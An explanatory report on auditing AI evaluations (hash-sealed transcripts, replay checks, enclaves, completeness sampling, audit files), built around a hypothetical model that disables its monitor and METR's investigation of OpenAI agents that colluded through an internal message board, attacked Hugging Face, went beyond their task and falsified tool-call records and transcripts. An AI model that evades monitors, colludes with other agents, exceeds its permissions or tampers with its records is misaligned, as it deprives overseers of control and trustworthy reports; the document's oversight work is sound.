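| Step | Hash the reviewer adds | Runs covered by the new hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run 211 | 211–212 |
| 2 | Runs 209–210 | 209–212 |
| 3 | Runs 213–216 | 209–216 |
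| 4 | Runs 217–224 | 209–224 |
| 5 | Runs 193–208 | 193–224 |
| 6 | Runs 225–256 | 193–256 |
| 7 | Runs 129–192 | 129–256 |
| 8 | Runs 1–128 | 1–256 |
| 9 | Runs 257–512 | 1–512 |
| 10 | Runs 513–1,000 | 1–1,000 |

If the last hash equals the published root, the transcript is the one the auditor sealed at position 212. The reviewer can check this without reading any of the other 999 transcripts. The ten hashes take up 320 bytes.

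For 1,000 transcripts, a plain published list of hashes would work nearly as well as the tree, since it takes up only 32 kilobytes. The tree becomes more useful as the number of transcripts grows. A list for a million transcripts would take up 32 megabytes, but with the tree, a reviewer could check any one of them using about 20 further hashes.

### What the seal does not prove

A matching root shows that the transcript has not changed since the auditor hashed it, but not that its content is true. If a harness fault or the model itself falsified a tool result before the hashing, the root will still match. To find the error, a reviewer has to compare the transcript with a record kept elsewhere, such as the server's log.

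The root also does not prove that the set is complete. An auditor could perform 1,200 runs, discard 200 and seal the rest, and all 1,000 remaining transcripts would pass the check.

Committing to a numbered list of runs before the test makes it harder to leave out runs unnoticed. The auditor writes down the numbers 1 to 1,000, the task version and settings for each, and the rule for repeating failed runs. The auditor then hashes the list, gets a timestamp for the hash and gives a reviewer a copy of the list. After the test, every number must have either a transcript or an explanation. If run 212 crashed and left nothing behind, position 212 in the tree contains a note about the crash, and the reviewer knows to ask about it.

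The auditor could still cheat by performing run 212 five times and keeping the most convenient version, or by registering several lists and revealing only one. Giving every attempt its own number makes repeats visible if the auditor is honest. To catch a dishonest auditor, the reviewer needs a count the auditor doesn't control, such as the model provider's record of requests. If the list has 1,000 runs and the provider served 1,300, the other 300 need an explanation. Publishing the lists in one public register would expose an auditor who had registered more than one.

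### Checking sealed records by replaying them

*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) adds a check on whether sealed records are true. The system audits fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, when a client pays an outside provider to do it. A dishonest provider might skip some of the training and invent the records.

1. Before training, the client and the provider agree on the starting model, data and settings, and publish hashes that fix them.
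2. At each training step, the provider hashes a record of the model's state before and after, the data used, the loss (a measure of the model's error) and the size of the update. Every few steps, it also saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the training state.
3. After the last step, the provider seals the records with a hash chain and a hash tree.
4. Only then does the auditor choose steps to check, partly at random.
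5. The provider hands over the checkpoint before each chosen step, and the auditor repeats the training from there and compares every bit with the sealed record.

The choice has to come after the seal. A provider that knew which steps the auditor would check could do only those honestly.

If k of N steps are false and the auditor checks s of them at random, the chance of checking at least one false step is 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s), where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. With ten checks among 200 steps, the chance is 5% for one false step, 23% for five and 41% for ten. By the same formula, a reviewer who compares a random 100 of the 1,000 sabotage transcripts with the server's log has a 10% chance of picking a falsified transcript if there is only one, and about an 80% chance of picking at least one if there are 15.

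In the main trial, Xia and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters for 100 steps and planted a false loss, a false update size and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps to check. Seven passed, and the eighth, step 35, failed because the provider had reported an update of zero and the replay gave about 0.085. The audit stopped there after about 145 seconds, while the training had taken 363 seconds. Separate checks aimed at the other two false steps caught both.

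Xia and colleagues also tried directing most of the checks at steps with unusual figures. On a smaller model, this cut the median audit time by 49% and 67% in two cases where the provider had changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. When the provider had skipped updates instead, this method singled out none of the five false steps, and the audit took 38% longer. The savings are also optimistic because Xia and colleagues used their knowledge of which steps were false to set the number of checks.

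Hashing and saving the records, which is all an auditor needs to seal them, added less than 1% to training time. The total slowdown was 13% to 50% for the larger model, nearly all of it from making the computation exactly repeatable.

ReplayAudit still assumes that the auditor can see the model's internal state and the training data, and has matching hardware and software. It also assumes that the provider can't predict the random choice, or prepare several seals and pick one afterwards. The full design takes its random numbers from a public source after the seal, but the prototype generated them locally and had no independent proof of when the seal was made. A pass covers only the steps the auditor replayed. Most outside testers of frontier models couldn't use the method on their test runs, because they can't load the model's saved state and restart it.

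### Running the test inside secure hardware

Secure hardware can tie a score to a particular model even if the developer won't reveal the model and the auditor won't reveal the test. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so the machine's operator can't read or change what runs there. The chip can also sign an attestation, a statement that includes a hash of the software it has loaded.

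In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the developer sends an encrypted model to the enclave and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions. The enclave decrypts them, runs the test and publishes a signed statement with the result and the hashes of the model, code and questions. Users can later get proof that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate design, an open-source server inside the enclave computes the hash of the secret model. Anyone can inspect the server's code, which gives them grounds to trust the hash without seeing the model.

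Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Because of memory limits, they had to use a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). An attestation can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but the 7.5-point gap is a reason to doubt that one model's score describes the other.

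The prototype was also slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 for an ordinary processor and $0.12 for a GPU. The enclave therefore cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as the GPU. They give the second ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the ordinary processor with the GPU.

Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, which removes most of this slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same machine with the protection on and off. With it on, well-configured models ran 1–3% slower, while standard setups ran 30–40% slower. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection holds.

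Developers have begun to try the approach on real models. OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for such tests, first ran a pilot with Anthropic and UK AISI that used an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own, according to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in August on a pilot in which an enclave on a GPU hid the test prompts from the developer and the model from the evaluator. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes it as the first such test with confidential material on both sides. CAISI plans research in the same area, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

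The design by Schnabl and colleagues has a serious gap for anyone who needs raw evidence, because the test code outputs only one aggregate result. In the sabotage test, readers would get a signed figure of 4.0% but no transcripts. The signature would prove which model and test produced the figure, but a judge model that misclassified memory failures as sabotage would still do so inside an enclave. An auditor could reduce the problem by having the enclave save encrypted transcripts and include their root hash in the signed statement. Reviewers with permission could then open the transcript of run 212 and check that it belonged to the attested test.

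*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes another way to examine material that nobody may remove. An AI auditor inside secure hardware reads the private files and answers a reviewer's questions about them. The trial ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview in an ordinary software container, so it tested the answers and the speed but not the hardware protection. A reviewer would also have to trust the AI auditor's judgement, being unable to check it against the files.

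All these designs require trust in the company that made the secure hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several companies' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. But a flaw in any one company's hardware could then leak the model and the test.

Who houses the machine also matters. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two practical attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that let someone with physical access to a machine extract secrets from its protected memory. Those secrets can include the keys that sign attestations, which would let the attacker sign a false one. Intel (2025) maintains that its protection does not cover such physical attacks, and *TEE Anchor* calls it unrealistic as of 2026 to wait for robust hardware fixes. An auditor who wants protection against the developer should therefore have a third party house the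 machine.

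## Checking whether the developer has supplied all the records

Seals and backups protect records that an auditor already has. In many audits, though, the developer holds the records and gives the auditor only some of them. The selection can mislead even if every file is genuine.

How much auditors see varies widely. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, so they could examine its reasoning but not the records behind it. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to internal tools and systems broadly comparable to that of its risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had a level of access between these two when they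 investigated how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face. That investigation has the most detailed public account.

### How a selection misleads

Suppose the developer ran the sabotage test itself, the model committed sabotage in 40 of 1,000 runs, and the developer gives the auditor 100 transcripts. If the developer picked them at random, the auditor should find about four cases. If the developer picked them by searching for the command that stops the monitor, the auditor may find all 40 and think the rate is 40%. If the developer picked runs in which the monitor was still working at the end, the auditor may find none.

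This is selection bias, a difference between a sample and the whole that comes from how someone chose the sample. It can happen without anyone being dishonest, and asking for more transcripts from the same search won't remove it. A search also finds only what the searcher thought to look for. If the model sometimes disabled the monitor by deleting its settings file, a search for the stop command would miss those runs, and neither the developer nor the auditor would learn that this kind of sabotage existed.

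### What METR and OpenAI agreed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found they could leave messages for each other in Artifactory, the internal service from which they downloaded software packages. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board there and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

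METR had published a proposal in July for investigating how agents behave after an incident like this. On 29 July it agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only test them?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
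5. Did the agents try to conceal what they did?
6. Did the agents collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the behaviour?

The first six resemble questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. Three topics from the proposal are missing: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. METR and OpenAI also left out how far the agents had compromised security and how well OpenAI had responded.

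OpenAI set the period. It told METR that it chose 26 June as the start because a model first gained administrator control of Artifactory that day, and 13 July as the end because the agents made their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face then. But virtually all the transcripts METR saw were from 7 July or later.

Several events happened outside that week, and METR investigated none of them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents left the first note for other agents in May and had reached the internet by 26 May. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July after an outage, which cleared the earlier message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company preserved the old system's storage, so a copy of that board may survive, but an auditor would have to know to ask for it. From 13 to 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's own network and gained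 administrator control of a research cluster. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so the two reports appearing on the same day isn't evidence that METR confirmed OpenAI's account.

### Two days that became six

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices. They could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice.

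| Visit | Transcripts | Message board entries | State of METR's conclusions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then all 1.2 million late on the last day | Nothing it could state with confidence |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | 1.2 million | Main types of message and some of the agents' reasoning, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
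| 15–16 August | 1,196 from a new search, making about 1,300 in all | 1.2 million | Who wrote and read the messages, how the large joint projects developed, and that agents had falsified some tool-call records |

On 3 August, METR sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data. METR offered to go ahead without that data as long as it could describe the gaps, and OpenAI chose that option because collecting everything would take substantial extra time. On the second visit, METR learned that OpenAI had assembled the 285 transcripts by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the vulnerabilities the agents used.

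METR then measured how much was missing. It drew 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and traced only three of those to the 285 transcripts. OpenAI searched in more detail and traced six. OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, about 300 of which were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. It estimated the actual share at roughly 30%, allowing for matches the search had missed. OpenAI offered METR a larger set of transcripts along with this result, so a simple test had done more to fill the gap than the original request.

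The new search returned every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the address of the main message board. Of the 1,196 transcripts it found, 1,074 came from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI had listed the same address among the indicators for the first set, so presumably the first search covered fewer transcripts or required other terms as well, or someone cut down the results. Knowing the search terms is therefore not enough to know how a selection was made.

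The fuller set changed METR's understanding of how the agents organised themselves. METR had assumed that "PHASEONE", which kept appearing in messages, was a stage of some joint project. On the third visit it learned that this was an agent's name. A later agent with a similar name had sent hundreds of assignments to others, about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. METR could establish such facts only by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which requires both agents' transcripts.

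*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the team discovered the agents' efforts to manipulate their transcripts on its second-to-last day. If the investigation had ended on 31 July as planned, the team would have missed them. The extra transcripts may not be the only reason for the discovery. Between the first visit and the third, OpenAI raised the speed at which METR could run its AI analysts from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and METR added a search aimed specifically at tampering.

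Some findings still rest on the 285 transcripts OpenAI first selected. For example, METR reports, based on samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, that agents often recognised that hacking Hugging Face was outside their task. It drew many such samples from the original 285, which may not represent the other agents well because OpenAI chose them for signs of intrusion. METR marks in footnotes many of the analyses it did not repeat on the full set.

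The full set was also incomplete. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them from moments when an agent saw the time, for instance by running the `date` command, and assumed that the steps in between were evenly spaced. To test this method, it hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and METR's estimates for these were accurate to within a few minutes. The estimates are good enough to show which day a project began, but often not which of two agents acted first.

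METR also couldn't run the internal model that powered about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant METR couldn't test whether the model would behave the same way again in the same situation.

An auditor without access to a model may also struggle to tell whether the developer has supplied the model's real answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated a developer that sometimes answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. They trained detectors on 1,500 small classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. Access to the classifiers' internal workings was decisive for catching the substitutions. The classifiers are far simpler than the agents at OpenAI,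 so the result only hints at what auditors of frontier models would face.

### Tracing 100 messages

On the third visit, METR repeated its completeness test on the larger set.

1. It drew 100 messages at random from those sent on the main board between 7 and 13 July, leaving out files.
2. For each message, it told an AI analyst to search all the transcripts for the exact action that sent it, and to try other methods if the first search failed.
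3. Where the analyst found only the likely author, METR looked for the reason that the action was missing.

The analyst found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, METR believed it had identified an agent in the set as the author, but the action was missing, in most cases because the transcript ended too early or a restart had wiped part of it. One message had no author in the set. (METR's breakdown by cause adds up to 101, probably because of a small counting error.)

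METR concluded that the agents in its set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The first figure accounts only for missing runs, while the second also accounts for missing parts of runs. An auditor needs both figures because a transcript can look complete even if it stops an hour early.

How much can a sample of 100 prove? Suppose a share *m* of all messages came from runs that the auditor doesn't have. The chance that *n* random messages all lead to a transcript is then (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *m* gives the limit:

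*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an auditor makes 30 checks and every one succeeds, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than about 9.5% of the records are missing. That limit falls to about 3% with 100 checks and 1% with 300. It hardly depends on the size of the archive, so 100 checks give about the same limit for a million messages as for 10,000.

METR's test had one miss in 100, so this formula doesn't quite fit, and the limit rises to about 4.7%. The best estimate is that 99% of messages came from agents in the set, but the sample alone only just rules out a figure below 95%. There were seven misses for captured activity, so the limit there is about 13%. "A little over 90%" is a best estimate, and the true figure could be somewhat lower.

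The calculation also assumes that the list the auditor samples from is complete. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for the main message board, and METR drew its sample from the same board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and any that cheated alone or communicated only in some other way could be missing from both the transcripts and the sample. OpenAI estimated that at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through Artifactory went through the main board. This matched METR's impression, but METR did not investigate it carefully. Agents also exchanged files on outside services, which the estimate does not cover.

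The test could also miss withheld transcripts from agents that posted little, because it samples messages rather than runs. The board held about 63,000 messages, not counting files. If 300 agents had each posted one message and OpenAI had withheld all their transcripts, a sample of 100 messages would have a 62% chance of including none of theirs.

OpenAI supplied both the list and the transcripts. When it copied the board on 20 July, agents had already gained enough control that deleting messages was feasible. METR saw no successful deletions and thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the copy, but could not rule it out.

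It's better to sample from a list that neither the developer nor the model could edit. For the attack itself, that list could be Hugging Face's own log of the agents' actions. In the sabotage test, the auditor could use a log, kept on a separate machine, of each time the monitor stopped. If that log shows 52 stops and the supplied transcripts account for only 40, the developer needs to explain the other 12.

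### Other ways to find missing records

An auditor should first ask how the developer selected the records. The answer should include the exact search, the archive and dates it covered, how many records matched and how many were removed afterwards. Ideally, the auditor writes the search and watches it run. These steps expose a badly designed search, but they don't show whether records had already disappeared from the archive.

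The auditor can also compare the supplied runs with billing or computing records. Suppose the 1,000 supplied runs of the sabotage test used 200 million tokens, but the usage records for the project show 260 million. The extra 60 million is enough for another 300 average runs, but it could also come from retries, debugging or the judge model, so the auditor has to ask what it was used for. This check is good at revealing large omissions but nearly useless for small ones, since a single run is only 0.1% of the total. It also misses runs charged to another project. A cloud company's invoice is better evidence than the developer's own usage figures, because the developer can't easily change it.

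The easiest check is to look for gaps in the numbering. If the runs are numbered in order and run 212 is missing, the auditor can ask for it. A gap doesn't prove that anyone withheld a record, because a crash may use up a number without leaving a transcript. Records may also be missing from an unbroken sequence, since the developer could have renumbered the files or left out the last 50. The check doesn't work on the many systems that give runs random identifiers.

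The developer can also give a written attestation, a formal statement for which someone takes responsibility. OpenAI attested that the transcripts METR reviewed were unredacted, and METR noticed no evidence to the contrary. That attestation covers the contents of each transcript but not whether other transcripts are missing. An attestation would be more useful if the developer specified which archive was searched, how it was searched, the dates covered and any known gaps.

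Even a careful and honest attestation can be wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, described three cases in which the company's models had reached real systems. In August, Anthropic discovered a fourth case dating from January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If Anthropic had attested in July that there were only three cases, it would have been honestly mistaken.

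Attestations can also control what an auditor may publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the terms of an assessment that Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, agreed with OpenAI in November 2026. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers still won't know what the staff told Apollo.

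Staff interviews can reveal records that the auditor didn't know to request. METR spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to find out how the company had assembled the datasets. But employees may not know what their colleagues know. OpenAI says that one of its teams saw an agent using the message board in late May, while the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not realise that the board existed. An auditor who had interviewed only those leaders would not have learned about the board, even if they had answered honestly.

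The developer may also choose whom the auditor meets. OpenAI will select the employees Apollo can interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An auditor in this position can ask to interview people by role, such as whoever maintains the log archive, and report any request the developer refuses.

### How METR and its critics judged the access

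METR called the investigation an "excellent precedent". OpenAI had let outsiders investigate while its own inquiry was under way, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and supplied more data when METR identified gaps. It did not have to do any of this. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which defines critical safety incidents narrowly.

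METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. It stands by its conclusions, but admits that its awareness of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future influenced judgement calls during drafting and editing. That admission is relevant to how much weight to give METR's praise, which is harder to check than its counts of transcripts and messages.

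Critics objected that OpenAI had dictated the terms. The Indian Express reported that the researchers could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices. Buck Shlegeris is the chief executive of Redwood Research, which supplied one of the three investigators. He said the investigators had covered only a small part of what happened, "and arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure mattered more for judging how severe the incident was. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, argued that outsiders get access to nuclear and aviation systems even though those industries also care about their intellectual property. OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use what it had learned to better support future investigations.

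The critics' strongest objection is about scope. Within the agreed week, METR could show that transcripts were missing, and OpenAI then supplied most of them. METR couldn't do the same for May, June or late July, because a completeness test can't reveal gaps in a period the auditor isn't allowed to examine. The findings about how agents collaborated during the attack are therefore much better supported than any conclusion about how serious the whole incident was.

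Later agreements differ in how much access they give auditors. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that many researchers think the company's November agreements with four assessors fall short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. CNA reports that METR's staff at Anthropic can use the company's internal tools. Auditors with that kind of access can run their own searches instead of relying on a selection made for them, but they can find only records that the developer has kept and that their accounts can reach.

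## Linking each finding to its evidence in the audit file

By the end of the sabotage test, the auditor holds 1,000 transcripts, the server's logs, the judge model's replies and a list of scores. A reviewer who receives all of this still can't check the 4.0% figure without knowing which files it came from and what the auditor did with them. The auditor therefore has to organise the audit file, the set of records that supports the report, so that a stranger can trace any finding back to the raw evidence.

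### The experienced-auditor test

Financial auditors have a long-standing test of whether their records, called working papers, are good enough. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 1215* requires a file from which an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job can understand what the auditors did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. ISA 230, the international standard, sets much the same test and adds the significant judgements behind the conclusions. The PCAOB adapted its version from a standard for US government audits. Amendments to two paragraphs of AS 1215 take effect on 15 December 2026 but don't change the test.

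"Experienced" means that the reader has a reasonable understanding of auditing and has studied the company's industry. For the sabotage test, that would be someone who has tested agents and knows how harnesses and judge models fail. This reader would know what a rubric is but couldn't be expected to know that the folder "final_2" replaced "final". Spoken explanations can clarify the written evidence but can't replace it.

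Before publishing, an auditor can check the file by giving a colleague who had no part in the test an hour to recompute the 4.0% figure from it and explain why run 212 counts as sabotage. Each question the colleague has to ask points to something missing from the file.

Bad work can pass this test, which measures only whether a reader can follow the work. For example, an audit file could perfectly document a rubric that treats memory failures as sabotage. The reader could at least find the rubric and object to it.

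### Which records count as original

US laboratory rules help auditors decide what the file must contain. The FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2023), or 21 CFR Part 58, covers laboratory safety studies of products such as drugs. It defines raw data as worksheets, records, memoranda and notes that result from original observations and activities and are "necessary for the reconstruction and evaluation of the report of that study". Exact copies and data from automated instruments also count.

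These rules don't apply to AI audits, but the definition works well for them. A copy of a transcript with a matching hash is exact, so it can replace the original. Neither a careful paraphrase nor an AI model's summary of run 212 can serve as a replacement. Like the judge model's replies, the summary still belongs in the file, with a label saying what it is.

### An index entry for the 4.0% finding

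AS 1215 requires a completion document that identifies every significant finding and either explains it or cites the records that explain it. For an AI audit, an index with one entry per finding would serve the same purpose. Here is an invented entry for the sabotage test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | "The model disabled its monitor in 4.0% of runs" |
| Applies to | Exact model version, safeguards off, task version 2 |
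| Calculation | 40 of 1,000 runs, none excluded; script and its code commit |
| Runs | 1 to 1,000, with a list of the 40 marked "sabotage" |
| Hashes | Root hash of the transcripts; hashes of the server's log, the scores and the judge's replies |
| Scorer | Judge model and version, rubric version 3, code commit |
| Human checks | Two people read all 40 marked runs and 100 of the 960 clean ones, chosen at random (list attached) |
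| Disagreements | Run 587: the model stopped the monitor, then restarted it. The second reader would not count this as sabotage (note attached) |
| Contrary evidence | Runs 18, 303 and 771: the monitor stopped because of memory failures, not counted. Runs 95 and 640: the server rejected the model's attempts to stop the monitor, not counted |
| Sign-off | Names and dates for the analyst, the second reader and the audit lead |

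A reviewer can use the hashes to confirm that these are the right files, then repeat the calculation in minutes, which leaves time for the disputed cases. A reviewer who agrees with the second reader about run 587 gets 39 in 1,000, or 3.9%, so that disagreement barely changes the result.

The two rejected attempts matter more because they turned up among only 100 of the clean runs. If the other 860 are similar, there were about 19 such attempts in all, and the model tried to disable its monitor in about 5.9% of runs. But two cases are too few for a good estimate, and the true rate of attempts could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. The finding is still correct with the word "disabled", but an auditor who wanted to write "tried to disable" would have to read many more clean transcripts first.

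AS 1215 requires both of these fields in financial audits. The file must include information that contradicts the auditor's final conclusions on significant matters, and a team member who disagrees with a conclusion should document the disagreement. The file must also identify the items the auditor inspected, either by listing them or by giving a rule for selecting them, such as every 40th invoice starting with number 452. "We checked a sample of clean runs" would not be enough, because a reviewer couldn't find the same 100 runs.

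The index has an "applies to" field because models and safeguards change. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to come with explicit assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. If the developer later replaces the model, anyone with the index can see which findings describe the old one.

Without an entry like this, a reader can see a number without its caveats. A table in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack counts 351 "trip-wire" messages, which came from scripts that agents left behind to spy on the scorer. About 40 pages later, METR says in an appendix that it expects most of the 351 to be false positives. Someone who copied the figure from the table could easily miss that caveat.

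### Closing the file and changing it later

Under AS 1215, auditors must finish their procedures, and supervisors their reviews, before the report comes out. They then have 14 days to assemble the complete file. The limit used to be 45 days, according to the notice of the change in the Federal Register (2024), and smaller firms got an extra year before the shorter limit applied to them. ISA 230 ordinarily allows 60 days. A deadline helps because people can forget within a few months why they excluded something.

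Once the file is closed, nobody may delete anything from it until the retention period ends. Auditors may add to it, but each addition needs a date, the name of the person who prepared it and the reason. The laboratory rules for corrections are similar. A change must not obscure the original entry, and the person making it must date it, explain it and identify themselves.

Suppose the auditor counted run 733 as sabotage, but three weeks after publication the developer shows that a scheduled update stopped the monitor. The auditor keeps the old scores and index entry unchanged, and adds the developer's evidence and a new entry giving 39 in 1,000. A reviewer can then see why the report and the latest entry differ. If the auditor had changed the original scores instead, the reviewer would find a published figure of 40, a file that supports 39 and a hash that no longer matches.

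### When an AI model did the reading

Recording who did the work is harder when an AI model did it. METR and Redwood Research relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than a thousand transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, most of them very long and often many millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens. METR says, surely correctly, that it could not have done a similar investigation in the time without AI. But the AI analysts also wrote well over a thousand pages, and METR couldn't check all of those either.

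Some of the mistakes were plain errors. One AI analyst left out a large amount of data from a draft figure, and METR didn't notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. Other mistakes were errors of judgement, which are harder to spot. One of the attacking agents used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with an innocent-sounding description, and the AI analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second AI analyst to review the case, and the second analyst replied that the first may have overstated the problem, since the other agents had approved the change.

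METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. Sol had also powered about 5% of the attackers. METR saw no sign that its analysts were lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the model's reliability. METR reports that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other kinds of tampering with the scorer, were around 50%. A reviewer can't properly interpret either figure without seeing the instructions behind it.

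The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, suggests in its guidance *AI in audit* (2025) that the file include the version of the tool and model, any configuration changes, the input data and prompts, and how the auditors used the output. Under the guidance, auditors who ran the tool several times may judge whether to document every run or only the last. That is too lenient for audits of AI models, because an auditor who tries five prompts and keeps one could be choosing between a result of 20% and one of 50%.

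Long chains of AI analysis need a record of every stage. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) warns that small errors can grow as one component processes another's output. METR's charts of what the agents were working on came from such a chain. Sol picked out the important messages, an AI analyst devised 56 categories of work, and another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the messages into them. METR did not have time to inspect what surrounding text Terra received. Terra was so unreliable at separating two of the broader groups that METR merged them. A reviewer with only the finished charts could not tell which stage had caused an error.

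### What to save before leaving the developer's premises

METR's team analysed the transcripts at OpenAI's offices and did much of the writing elsewhere. Several footnotes in its report show what this cost:

- It lost track of which agent had written one of the passages of reasoning it quotes.
- It wasn't sure who had told an agent to look for Hugging Face credentials.
- It pieced together one message from two fragments and couldn't confirm that they belonged together.
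- It couldn't tell from an AI analyst's notes whether an agent that had agreed to sacrifice its own task for an experiment actually did so.

METR's list of the searches it ran on its first visit ends with "some other sweeps we no longer recall". This doesn't undermine the main findings, and METR deserves credit for admitting it. But the gaps in the list were avoidable, and nobody can now fill them without OpenAI's help.

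A deadline counted from publication would not have prevented them. METR's last day on site was 16 August, and its report came out on 26 August. Under the 14-day rule, it could have kept assembling its file until 9 September, more than three weeks after it lost access to the transcripts. When the evidence is on someone else's premises, the deadline has to be the moment the auditor leaves. By then, the file should contain the following items.

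| Item | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every analysis prompt, including abandoned ones | What the AI analyst was looking for, and whether the definition changed |
| Model version, settings and the exact text the model received | Whether it saw the whole transcript |
| Full output of each stage | Where an error came in |
| Transcript and step number for every quotation and anecdote | Which agent it was, and what happened next |
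| The passages people read, how they chose them and what they decided | Which claims a human has checked |
| Counts of false alarms and missed cases | How far to trust the totals |

The last item needs two checks. To count false alarms, someone reads the cases that the AI analyst flagged. METR's search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real. Missed cases are harder to count because they could be in any transcript that the search did not flag. METR's search for falsified tool calls found 96 transcripts, and its 7% figure is based on that count. But METR knows of several that the search missed, including one from the agent that started the main message board. So 96 is a minimum, and METR did not measure how many more there might be.

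An auditor can estimate how many cases a search misses by reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. If each transcript takes a person weeks to read, the auditor could plant known cases instead. For example, if the auditor adds 20 falsified tool calls to copies of the transcripts and the search finds 15, it is probably missing about a quarter of the cases of that kind. It may miss a much larger share of subtler cases.

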